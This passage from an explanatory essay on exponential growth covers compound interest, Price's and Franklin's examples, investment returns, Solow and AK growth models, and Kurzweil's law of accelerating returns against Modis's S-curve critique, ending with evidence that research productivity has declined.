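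The formula holds only if the owner reinvests all the interest and a large sum earns the same percentage as a small one. If the interest rate is 5% and the owner spends half the interest, the sum grows 2.5% a year and doubles every 28 years. If the percentage return falls as the sum grows, growth is slower than exponential.

Crediting interest more often makes little difference, because each payment is proportionally smaller. A bank that pays 5% a year in monthly instalments gives its customers 5.12%, and even instalments every second would give only 5.13%. Bacteria that divide twice as often, however, grow much faster, because each division still produces a whole new bacterium.

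### Price's penny

The best-known illustration of compound interest comes from an argument about the British national debt, which stood at about £140 million in 1772. The Welsh minister Richard Price, in *An Appeal to the Public, On the Subject of the National Debt*, urged Parliament to restore its sinking fund, a pool of tax money for paying off debt. Whenever the fund paid off some debt, the interest saved could be used to pay off more. Price compared this to sowing a grain of corn, then sowing its whole harvest, and so on.

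Richard Price calculated that one penny invested at 5% compound interest at the birth of Christ would have been worth more than 150 million Earths of solid gold by 1772. If the owner had never reinvested the interest, the penny and its interest would have come to seven shillings and fourpence halfpenny.

At the gold price of the time, the answer is closer to 50 million Earths, though at 5% interest the penny would make up the missing factor of three in only 22 years. By about the year 600, it would have been worth more than all the gold ever mined. Interest has to come from a borrower, and Price's calculation doesn't include one. Similarly, someone who keeps sowing the whole corn harvest runs out of fields.

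Price's calculations for the sinking fund were less fanciful. A fund of £200,000 a year, paying off debt at 5%, would clear £262 million in 86 years if all the interest it freed stayed in the fund. If the government spent that interest, the fund would clear only £17.2 million. Price then supposed that ministers took the fund's money every other year. This would cut the £262 million to £28 million, far less than the half he thought most people would expect. The interruptions halve the number of rounds of growth, which reduces the growth factor to its square root. One pound becomes £66 after 86 rounds at 5%, but only about £8 after 43.

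He wrongly concluded that a state could gain by borrowing to feed the fund, even at a higher rate than it paid on its old debts. In his example, Parliament borrows half a million pounds a year from 1716. By 1772 the fund has paid off £100 million of debt at 4%, in return for £28 million of new loans, an apparent gain of £72 million. But taxpayers have also paid interest on the new loans. If the government had borrowed nothing and put those same taxes into the fund, it would have paid off the same £72 million. Borrowing at 4% to repay debt at 4% gains nothing, so the whole gain comes from the extra taxes.

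### Franklin's two bequests

Benjamin Franklin, a friend of Price's, set up a real experiment. In 1789 he added a codicil to his will that left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*, he got the idea from a French correspondent, Mathon de la Cour. The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to young married tradesmen, who would repay a tenth of the loan each year. The cities would then lend out the repayments.

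Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century. The city would spend £100,000 of it on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years, by which time it would have grown to £4,061,000. At the rate at which Boston received its £1,000, his forecasts and the actual sums in dollars were:

| | Franklin's forecast, each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,444 | 4,444 | 4,444 |
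| After 100 years | 582,000 | 391,000 | about 100,000 |
| After 200 years | 18 million | nearly 5 million | about 2 million |

Philadelphia's figure for the first century comes from *Ben Franklins Gift That Keeps On Giving* (American History, 2009). *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) gives the two funds' combined value in 1991 as $6.5 million, compared with a forecast of $36 million.

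Boston's fund grew by nearly 4.6% a year in its first century. That was less than half a percentage point short of 5%, but it left the fund a third below the forecast. (Vierling (1923), in *The Franklin Trust*, puts a higher value on the original pounds and gets 4.46%.) Philadelphia's fund grew by a little over 3% a year.

Boston soon ran short of borrowers. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960) recounts that nearly all the money was on loan in the first few years, but less than 6% was by 1836 and none was after 1886. Fewer young men served apprenticeships, and applicants struggled to find the two citizens who had to guarantee each loan. Guarantors had reason to be wary, since they had repaid all or part of at least 50 of the 91 loans made since 1811, according to a letter from the fund's treasurer reproduced in *Philadelphia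 and Boston During the Early Times*. On four loans, neither the borrower nor the guarantors could pay the rest.

Even with plenty of apprentices, the fund would have grown too large for its purpose. Franklin capped each loan at £60, so £131,000 would have needed over 2,000 borrowers at a time, and £4 million nearly 68,000. He partly foresaw this and allowed Boston to lend any surplus to neighbouring towns. Instead, the managers put most of the money with an insurance company, where it could keep growing without being lent to tradesmen.

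The city took its share in 1894, which left about $102,000 for the second century. In 1923 Vierling calculated that this would reach $7.2 million by 1991 if it grew as fast as before, or $2.9 million at the 3.5% that life insurers then assumed. The fund grew 49-fold, to nearly $5 million, or about 4.1% a year. But American prices rose roughly sixteenfold over the same period, so the fund could buy only about three times as much as in 1894. Its real return, after inflation, was a little over 1% a year.

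People also try to spend funds that are meant to be left alone. American History reports that officials diverted large sums from both funds, to the public debt in Philadelphia and to construction projects in Boston. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature voted to end Boston's trust 33 years early and give the money to a technical school, but the court refused to allow it. Price had described a similar problem with the British sinking fund. The law of 1716 reserved its income for paying off debt, and for about ten years ministers chose to borrow before they began spending the fund on other things.

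### What investors actually keep

A small yearly deduction has a large effect over a century. At 5% a year, £1 grows to £131. A tax that takes a fifth of the interest lowers the rate to 4% and the final sum to £51. If a manager also charges 1% of the fund each year, the rate falls to 3% and the final sum to £19. After inflation at 2.9%, the American average since 1900, that £19 buys only about 10% more than the original £1 did.

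Volatility lowers growth too, even when the average return stays the same. Suppose an investment gains 50% one year and loses 40% the next, over and over. Its average return is +5%. But £100 becomes £150 and then £90, because the 40% loss falls on a larger sum than the 50% gain did. The investor loses 10% every two years, or about 5% a year:

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

After 20 years the £100 has shrunk to £35, whereas a steady 5% a year would have turned it into £265. The compound return is roughly the average return minus half the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the returns from their mean. Here each return is 45 percentage points from the mean, and half of 0.45² is about 0.10, so an average return of 5% becomes a compound loss of about 5% a year.

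If a coin toss decides whether each investor gains 50% or loses 40% each year, the average wealth of a large group grows by 5% a year. But after 20 years about three-quarters of them have less than they started with, and a lucky few hold most of the money. A typical investor does better by keeping part of the money in cash and restoring that split every year. With half in cash, a good year brings a 25% gain and a bad year a 20% loss, which cancel exactly. With three-quarters in cash, the fund grows by about 0.6% a year if good and bad years are equally common.

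Actual markets have done much better than this example. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, give these results for a dollar invested in the United States from 1900 to 2025:

| | Real return per year | Growth after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 6.6% | 3,296-fold |
| Long-term government bonds | 1.6% | 7.5-fold |
| Treasury bills | 0.5% | 1.8-fold |

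These are compound returns, so they already include the loss from volatility, which for shares has been roughly two percentage points a year. They exclude taxes and fees, and apply only to an investor who reinvested every dividend for 126 years. Someone who spent 4% of the shareholding each year would have ended up with about 19 times the original purchasing power instead of 3,296 times.

War and default can interrupt growth for decades or end it. Dimson and colleagues count the two world wars among the six worst episodes for large stock markets since 1900. Shares and bonds have several times lost more than 70% of their real value. At 6.6% a year, recovering from a 70% loss takes about 19 years. German bondholders lost almost everything in the hyperinflation of 1923, as did owners of Russian shares after the revolution of 1917.

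Histories of successful markets leave out such losses. The *Yearbook* finds that shares beat bonds and bills in all 21 countries with continuous records, a group that excludes countries where revolutionaries closed the stock exchange. If every market had a 1% risk of total loss each year, about 28% would survive for 126 years, and no one could tell from the survivors' returns how large the risk had been. The full database does include episodes of permanent loss, according to Investment Officer.

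The American stock market has also been unusually successful. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (1999), by Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann, compared 39 markets from 1921 to 1996. American shares rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, excluding dividends. This was the highest rate of any country, and the median elsewhere was 0.8%. *Stocks for the Long Run?* (2022), by Aizhan Anarkulova, Scott Cederburg and Michael O'Doherty, studied 39 developed countries and estimated a 12% chance that a diversified investor in shares would lose purchasing power over 30 years. An investor in 1900 didn't know which country would do best, so the 6.6% is a poor guide to what they could have expected. Marsh himself expects slower compounding from now on, according to Investment Officer.

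### From one fortune to a whole economy

The American economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, much more slowly than shares with all dividends reinvested. That gap can't last for ever. If a fortune equal to a thousandth of a country's yearly output grew at 6.6% a year while the economy grew at 3%, it would equal the country's yearly output after about 200 years. About 80 years later, the yearly income from it would exceed everything the country produced.

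One investor's wealth can grow faster than the economy as long as most other investors spend their dividends. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), Thomas Piketty argued that returns on wealth usually exceed economic growth, and that wealth therefore tends to become more concentrated. His argument doesn't depend on anyone reinvesting everything. At these rates, a family that reinvests 45% of its returns keeps pace with the economy. But if everyone reinvested everything, they could keep earning the same returns only if there were enough new factories, houses and machines to buy, all earning as much as the old ones.

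Robert Solow explained in 1956 why they wouldn't. With the same number of workers and the same technology, each additional machine adds less than the last. A bakery with one baker gains a lot from a second oven and almost nothing from a tenth. Write Y for output and K for capital (here K is not a ceiling). A typical version of Solow's model is

Y = K^(1/3)

so that eight times the capital gives only twice the output. If people save and invest 20% of output, while 5% of the capital wears out each year, capital changes by

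dK/dt = 0.2Y − 0.05K

| Capital | Output | Invested | Worn out | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 15% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 7.6% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 2.9% |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

When capital reaches 8, all investment goes into replacing what wears out, and growth stops. Doubling the saving rate to 40% restarts growth, but only until output reaches 2.83. Even if people saved everything, output would level off at 4.47.

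Growth can continue in this model if technology keeps improving. Better technology raises output from the same capital. The extra output pays for more investment, and capital and output then grow at the same rate. The return on capital doesn't fall, so investors can go on earning it for a century or more. In 1957 Solow estimated that output per hour of work in the United States had doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that technical progress accounted for seven-eighths of the increase. He measured progress as the growth left after subtracting capital's contribution, so it also included things like better schooling.

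The Soviet Union comes close to a test of growth through heavy investment. Its growth slowed from the 1950s to the 1980s even though capital kept rising faster than output. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer concluded in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995) that unusually severe diminishing returns to capital could explain this. Soviet machines seem to have been poor substitutes for workers, so each additional machine raised output by less. The data also fit a slowdown in technical progress, so they don't clearly confirm Solow's model.

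### When more capital is enough

In what economists call the "AK" model, output is simply proportional to capital:

Y = AK

A is now a constant, the output from each unit of capital. With saving still at 20% of output and wear at 5% of capital, capital grows at a rate of 0.2A − 0.05 a year. If A is 0.4, that is 3% a year, however much capital there is. Raising saving to 40% lifts growth to 11% permanently, whereas in Solow's model it raises growth only temporarily.

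Charles Jones tested this prediction in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995). Investment had risen as a share of output in many rich countries since the Second World War, but their growth rates had shown no lasting increase. This is strong evidence that the AK model didn't describe those economies, at least if capital has its usual meaning of buildings and equipment.

For the model to apply, everything that limits production would have to grow along with capital, so the second oven would need to come with a second baker. Sergio Rebelo showed in 1991 that this could happen if capital included people's skills and education could keep increasing them at a constant rate. Years of schooling can't keep doubling, so people would have to learn increasingly useful things in the same time. Research funded by reinvested profits might supply this new knowledge, provided that ideas didn't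 become harder to find. Machines that did all human work, including building more machines, would remove the shortage of bakers more directly.

Land and raw materials would still be limited, but they might not matter for a long time. If scarce inputs that nobody can produce account for a tenth of production, output rises with K^0.9 instead of K. With growth starting at 3% a year, capital could still grow to 110 times its starting level before growth stopped. If those inputs account for a twentieth, it could grow to about 12,000 times its starting level. These figures assume that machines can always make up for scarce materials, at a rising cost. If each machine needs a fixed amount of some metal, growth stops when the metal runs out, just as a bacterial culture stops growing when it runs out of sugar.

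Even an economy that met all these conditions would grow only exponentially. Doubling A from 0.4 to 0.8 would raise growth from 3% to 11% a year, but growth would then stay at 11%. Growth would keep accelerating only if A kept rising, which requires better machines as well as more of them.

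## Does Kurzweil's argument survive the S-curve objection?

Kurzweil argues that machines will keep improving at an accelerating rate because each generation of technology helps people build the next. He calls this the "law of accelerating returns". Critics usually object that exponential growth in nature always flattens into an S-curve. Kurzweil agrees, and his argument includes S-curves.

### The law of accelerating returns

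Kurzweil introduced the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and listed its premises in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Evolution builds on its own products, because the methods that come out of one stage help to create the next.
2. The rate of progress in any evolutionary process therefore rises exponentially.
3. Technology is an evolutionary process, and a continuation of biological evolution.
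4. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, which raises the growth rate itself.
5. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, gives exponential growth only until it exhausts its potential. Its history is an S-curve.
6. A new method then takes over, so the overall trend stays exponential or speeds up.

His main example is computing. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The machines used five successive methods: mechanical calculation, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only the fifth method, and he expected it to end by 2019 but the overall trend to continue.

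Premise 4 gives him a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, though it never becomes infinite.

His 2005 book also forecasts that researchers will work out the brain's methods and copy them into software. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps his two best-known dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) summarises him as predicting that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with AI.

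Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. Lenski's bacteria also build on their own products, yet their fitness rises ever more slowly. Premise 1 gives no value for r, and neither does Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper, and that computers now work out many details of their successors' designs. That feedback is real, but each design may also be harder than the last.

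The argument also depends on resources not running out. According to an online summary, *The law of accelerating returns*, Kurzweil considers the resources "relatively unbounded" because an evolutionary process draws on its own growing order and on the variety of its surroundings. But chip factories also need money, energy and engineers.

Kurzweil could answer that bacteria growing in one flask are like a single method approaching its limit. His argument then depends almost entirely on premise 6, that a better method always arrives.

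### Twenty thousand years of progress

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every ten years. If so, the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to have given each decade the rate it reaches at its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460

With smooth growth the total is about 14,800. Either way, it is roughly a thousand times the twentieth century's progress. Nobody can check the forecast directly, because there is no unit for measuring a "year of progress".

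Kurzweil wrote in his 2005 book that the first twenty years' worth of progress would take 14 years and the next would take seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess kept halving the interval. He calculated that after about 27 years, all the technological change of the twentieth century would fit into eight hours, which he considered absurd. The intervals in his sequence, 14 + 7 + 3.5 + …, never add up to more than 28 years, so the sequence has a finite-time singularity. But Kurzweil's rule is that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, which doesn't produce that sequence. Under his rule, twenty years' worth of progress would still take about three years in 2027. Bess mistakenly replaced exponential growth with hyperbolic growth, although Kurzweil's "14, then seven" makes that an easy mistake.

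### The milestones chart

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration before computers is a chart of major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line. Two billion years separate the first life from complex cells, while 14 years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web.

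Critics replied that Kurzweil had picked the events himself, so he added a second chart that combines fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Its points follow much the same line as those in the first chart.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected these lists for his own research, rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) openly acknowledges the flaws in his data. One list came without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a biology professor's class assignment. He grouped 302 events into 28 clusters and assumed that all 28 were about equally important.

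A larger problem is that people remember recent events better. Suppose a historian lists three events for each tenfold stretch of time, because older events have to be more important to make the list. The dates might be 10, 22, 46, 100, 215, 464 and 1,000 years ago. The gaps shrink steadily towards the present and form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, even if history never accelerated. A historian in the year 1000 could have drawn the same line, ending in the year 1000. Combining fifteen lists doesn't remove this bias, because their compilers all lived at about the same time. Modis recalls someone telling him he should have included Facebook because it was "just as important as the Internet".

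Some of the acceleration is surely real, since world output and population grew much faster in the industrial era than before it. But the chart can't show how much of it is real or when a singularity would happen. Kurzweil rejected an attempt to extend the line past the present, writing that the chart's only point was that acceleration had occurred.

Modis fitted two curves to the 28 clusters. In the first, the change each milestone brings grows exponentially from one milestone to the next, which puts the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon afterwards. He calls this curve exponential, but measured in years it is hyperbolic, because each gap between milestones is about half the last. In the second, the change each milestone brings rises and then falls, which puts the next milestones in 2033 and 2078.

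He preferred the second curve, partly because he saw no obvious candidate for a new milestone in 2012. That autumn a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which helped start the current AI boom. Whether this counts as a milestone is a matter of opinion, as is much of the evidence on both sides.

### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains forecasts for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil counted 108 for 2009 and judged 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct" (they would come true within a few years), three partly correct, two about ten years early and one wrong.

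The science journalist John Rennie disputed this tally in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Kurzweil had counted as correct his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, but according to a market survey, they would make up only about 6% of the non-memory chip market even in 2015. Kurzweil also defended a forecast about displays built into glasses by saying that a few such products existed.

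Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's forecasts instead. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* summarized the results for the 2009 predictions as slightly under a third true, a third false and a third somewhere in between. For the 2019 predictions, 34 volunteers made more than 3,000 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages for each grade.

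| Forecasts for | Graded by | True | In between | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| 2009 | Volunteers | just under a third | about a third | about a third |
| 2019 | Volunteers | 12% | 37% | 52% |

These percentages depend on how the grader divides the text. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers had to count the first statement as false and the second as true.

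His worst forecasts for 2019 were about virtual reality, including convincing artificial touch. He did better on software. He expected wide use of neural networks, and speech recognition and machine translation became good enough for everyday use about when he said. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) studied his record alongside four other well-known cases and concluded that experts are generally overconfident.

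Computer hardware is a fairer test, because the law should work best there. Kurzweil estimated that matching the brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer to reach it by 2020. Japan's K computer reached it in 2011. The best graphics card for home computers in 2020 managed about 3.6 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second, nearly 300 times too few, although it could do simpler calculations several times faster.

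Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) and found that speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. That is a 64-fold improvement over 15 years, whereas doubling every year would have given nearly 33,000-fold. Kurzweil was right that computing would keep improving exponentially, but his law required the doubling time to get shorter, and it got longer.

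Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is still open. Rennie reported in 2010 that neuroscientists and AI researchers considered it highly unrealistic, but it looks much less unrealistic now.

### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong because they expect progress to continue at its present rate, when the rate is rising. Psychologists have found good evidence for this kind of bias.

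In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for its value five years later. If the pattern continues, the answer is about 22,000. In such experiments, two-thirds of the answers were often less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and people with daily experience of growth did no better. Wagenaar and a colleague later found the same bias when people watched duckweed spread over a pond, almost exactly the situation in Kurzweil's story of the lily pads.

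*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), by Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, looked for the bias outside the laboratory, using American surveys that asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments. People guessed the total repayment, then the interest rate it implied. Repaying $1,200 means paying about 35% a year, though it is tempting to answer 20%. Nearly everyone guessed too low, and those with larger errors tended to borrow more and save less. Much of the error comes from forgetting that the debt shrinks every month, so the question isn't a pure test of exponential growth.

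Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff measured the bias more directly in 2016 by paying a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers. About a third ignored compounding completely. Joris Lammers and colleagues found in March 2020 that Americans underestimated how fast coronavirus cases had been growing. Warning people about the bias improved their answers, which it had not done in Wagenaar and Sagaria's study.

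All these experiments test whether people can extend a given curve, not whether the real trend will keep following it. In late March 2020, confirmed American cases had just passed 100,000 and were doubling every three days. Five more weeks at that rate would have taken them past the entire population. Adding about 18,000 cases a day, the latest daily increase, would have given about 700,000. People changed their behaviour, which slowed the growth, and the actual figure on 1 May was 1.1 million, much closer to the linear projection than to the exponential one.

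### Is there only tenfold growth left?

Modis argues that every exponential in nature turns out to be the early part of a logistic curve. He also claims to know roughly how much growth remains at Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", where a trend starts to look explosive.

His calculation compares an S-curve with the exponential that it follows at first. If the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, then

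exponential = S-curve / (1 − p)

In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis concludes that any trend now approaching its knee can grow only another seven- to tenfold. He gets the lower limit by comparing an S-curve with an exponential. When the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the exponential is 15% higher, a gap that Modis thinks nobody could overlook. So a trend that still looks exponential must be below 13% of its ceiling, and has at least sevenfold growth left. He bases the upper limit on common sense. A tree seedling less than a tenth of its final height may die under an animal's foot, and he thinks a process below 10% of its ceiling can't seriously affect society. His historical cases widen the range slightly. Cumulative American oil production was at about 7% of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all the horses, which left room for 14-fold growth.

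The calculation supports the "at least" but not the "at most". A process can affect society long before it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, as Modis's example of computer chips shows. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to double no more than three more times. The latest processor on his chart, Intel's Poulson, has 3.1 billion, so three doublings would put the ceiling at about 25 billion. Personal computers had already transformed office work by 1999, when Intel's Pentium III had 9.5 million transistors, or 0.04% of that ceiling.

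The ceiling was also too low. The M3 Max, a laptop chip Apple introduced in 2023, has 92 billion transistors. Modis's other dated forecasts were also wrong. He expected the share of people online to stop at 72% in the United States and about 67% in the European Union, and at 33% in the rest of the world for some years. More than 90% of Americans and Europeans are now online, and about two-thirds of the whole world was online by 2024. He expected American economic growth to slow from 2013 onwards, but it has averaged about 2.5% a year since, faster than in the decade before.

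Modis also argues that society restrains runaway trends without anyone planning it. For some sixty years from the mid-1920s, American road deaths stayed at about 24 a year per 100,000 people, even though the number of cars soared. But the rate has since fallen by about half, so 24 wasn't a natural equilibrium.

### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

These forecasts failed for a mathematical reason. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, growth compares with the matching exponential like this:

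| S-curve | Matching exponential | S-curve lags by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 111 | 10% |
| 200 | 250 | 20% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 900 | 9,000 | 90% |

The ceiling is harder to spot than the table suggests, because a forecaster never sees the middle column. They have only the S-curve's data and must fit an exponential to it. If they fit one to the rise from 1 to 100, a slightly lower growth rate removes more than half of the gap, and the fitted exponential stays within about 5% of the data throughout. Few measurements of technology are that accurate. With errors of 10%, a forecaster whose data stop at 100 can't reliably distinguish a ceiling of 1,000 from one of 10,000, or from no ceiling at all.

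World population is a good example. Modis fitted an S-curve to the years from 1900 to 2009 and got a ceiling below ten billion. When he fitted the same kind to all the data since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, which population would reach around 2700. He put the uncertainty for that fit alone at up to 75% either way. The ceiling that Pearl and Reed calculated for the United States in 1920 failed for the same reason.

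Forecasters usually can't identify the ceiling from the data until growth is well on its way to it. Before then, a good fit to Kurzweil's exponential curve or Modis's logistic curve isn't evidence for one over the other. To find the ceiling sooner, forecasters have to study what causes it, such as the amount of sugar in the flask or the size of an atom compared with a transistor.

### From one S-curve to the next

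In a reply that the publisher printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil argued that Modis confused single methods with the trend that spans them. He said that transistors per chip and internet users were the wrong measures, and that the right one for computing was calculations per second per dollar, which had kept improving through five methods. He added that car accidents, population and GDP were not information technologies and had nothing to do with his thesis.

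This last point is hard to reconcile with his 2005 book, which lists "the size of the economy" among the things that grow exponentially. But he has a good reason to treat computing separately. Engineers can store and process the same information with less and less matter, whereas aeroplanes still have to carry passengers of the same size. Aircraft designers replaced propellers with jets, in line with premise 6, yet the speed record for jet aircraft dates from 1976 and airlines no longer fly faster than sound.

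Modis accepts that one S-curve can follow another, but expects a lull between them. He also thinks that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve. As examples of growth in waves, he cites the discovery of the chemical elements, which came in four waves, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three.

Whether a lull occurs depends on when the new method starts. Suppose a method begins at 1, doubles every year at first and has a ceiling of 1,000. It reaches about 500 in year 10 and then slows down. If a better method starts at 1 in year 10 and also doubles every year, it doesn't reach 1,000 until year 20, so the best available performance only doubles in that decade. If the better method instead starts alongside the old one, at a quarter of its performance, it reaches 1,000 in year 12. Performance then takes two years to double from 500 instead of one, which people might not notice.

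In computing, successor technologies started early. Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947, when vacuum-tube computers had only just appeared. Modis had expected about a decade of slow growth in internet use, but the number of users roughly doubled in the decade after he wrote. He also tried to use the time between new versions of Windows to estimate how close it was to its limits. Windows XP had lasted longest, and he took the shorter lives of later versions as a sign that the technology was 69% to 80% exhausted. But Microsoft then waited more than six years to replace Windows 10, longer than it had taken to replace XP.

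So S-curves can join without lulls, but they might not. For the combined trend to stay exponential, new methods also have to arrive at regular intervals, and each has to raise performance by the same multiple. Kurzweil says computing has improved by a factor of trillions. If that means one trillion over five methods, each method improved performance about 250-fold on average. If future methods also give 250-fold but each takes twice as long as the one before, the growth rate halves with each method, and the trend stops being exponential even if performance never reaches a ceiling.

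Kurzweil partly concedes this. In his reply to Kevin Kelly, he wrote that anyone extending an exponential must check that methods to support it are available and won't run out. Premise 6 is therefore a forecast that needs separate evidence for each technology, and calling it a law doesn't supply that evidence. For computing, he offers three-dimensional chips as the sixth method and calculates from physics that another trillions-fold improvement is possible. A trillion-fold improvement is 40 doublings, which would take 40 years at one doubling a year, but a century at the pace Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found. Physical limits also show only what is possible, and engineers may run out of affordable ideas long before they reach them.

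Kurzweil's argument is stronger when he points out that hardware isn't the only thing improving. He cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is a favourable example, and other algorithms have improved much less, but it shows that computers could keep becoming more capable even if chips stopped improving.

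Vernor Vinge, who also commented on Modis's chapter, asked how much computing power and what software would be enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress would reach that level. We can't tell from the shape of the curve alone, because an S-curve with a high enough ceiling would pass that level before it flattened, and a steady exponential could take centuries to reach it.

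## Is technical progress bought with exponentially growing inputs?

One of Kurzweil's premises was that people spend more on a technology as it gets better. A similar argument in economics works like compound interest. Better technology makes a society richer, so a society that always spends a fixed share of its income on research, say 3%, can fund more research, which improves technology again. Reinvesting in machines alone runs into Solow's diminishing returns, but a good idea can improve every machine at once.

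Write A for the level of technology and L for the number of people, and suppose that output is simply A times L. A share s of output goes to research, and each unit of research spending adds an amount α to technology. Then

dA/dt = αsLA

This is exponential growth at the rate αsL, and it requires no increase in population or in the share spent on research. The argument's weak point is its assumption that α is constant, meaning that a given sum buys the same improvement however much researchers have already discovered.

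### Eighteen times the researchers

Researchers' wages rise with everyone else's, so a fixed share of income always pays for the same number of researchers. If the argument is right, a constant number of researchers should therefore produce constant percentage growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested this in several fields. It defined research productivity as a field's yearly percentage improvement divided by its "effective" number of researchers, which is the number of graduates the field's research budget could hire at average graduate pay.

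Moore's law is their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers at about 40 chip and equipment makers rose 18-fold. Since 18 times as many researchers produced the same growth rate, research productivity fell 18-fold. If productivity had stayed constant, transistor numbers would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014.

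The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. When the economists weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, they found an 8-fold fall. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel's growth exaggerates the trend because it did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
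|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Breast cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

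American crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing at a fairly steady 1.5% a year, while research on them multiplied. Research productivity therefore fell, except that for cotton it rose slightly if research on pests and weeds is also counted.

The medical figures use different units. For drugs, the economists counted new approvals, which have shown little trend. For cancer, they divided the years of life saved by the number of published trials. In the mid-1980s, each breast cancer trial was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was less than one. Research productivity had risen in the decade before the mid-1980s, so it can increase for a time before it declines.

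Kurzweil could reply that chips and corn are single methods, and that progress continues because people move on to new ones. The last row of the table is a partial answer. It covers the whole economy, including every new industry since the 1930s, and the fall there is larger than for chips. (It is also less reliable, because economy-wide productivity depends on much besides research.)

Bloom and colleagues describe the trend with a formula in which growth depends on the number of researchers S and gets harder as technology advances:

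(dA/dt)/A = αSA^(−β)

With a constant number of researchers, this is dA/dt = kA^r, with r equal to 1 − β. The compound-interest argument holds only if r is 1. The estimates imply an r of about 0.8 for chips, −2.4 for the whole economy and −6.2 for corn seed. So chips have the mildest diminishing returns of the three, and the productivity of chip research fell so far only because chips improved so much.

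If the number of chip researchers had stopped growing, progress would have continued but slowed. At an r of 0.8, the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to four after about 14 years. For the economy as a whole, a growth rate of 1.5% a year would halve in about 20 years.

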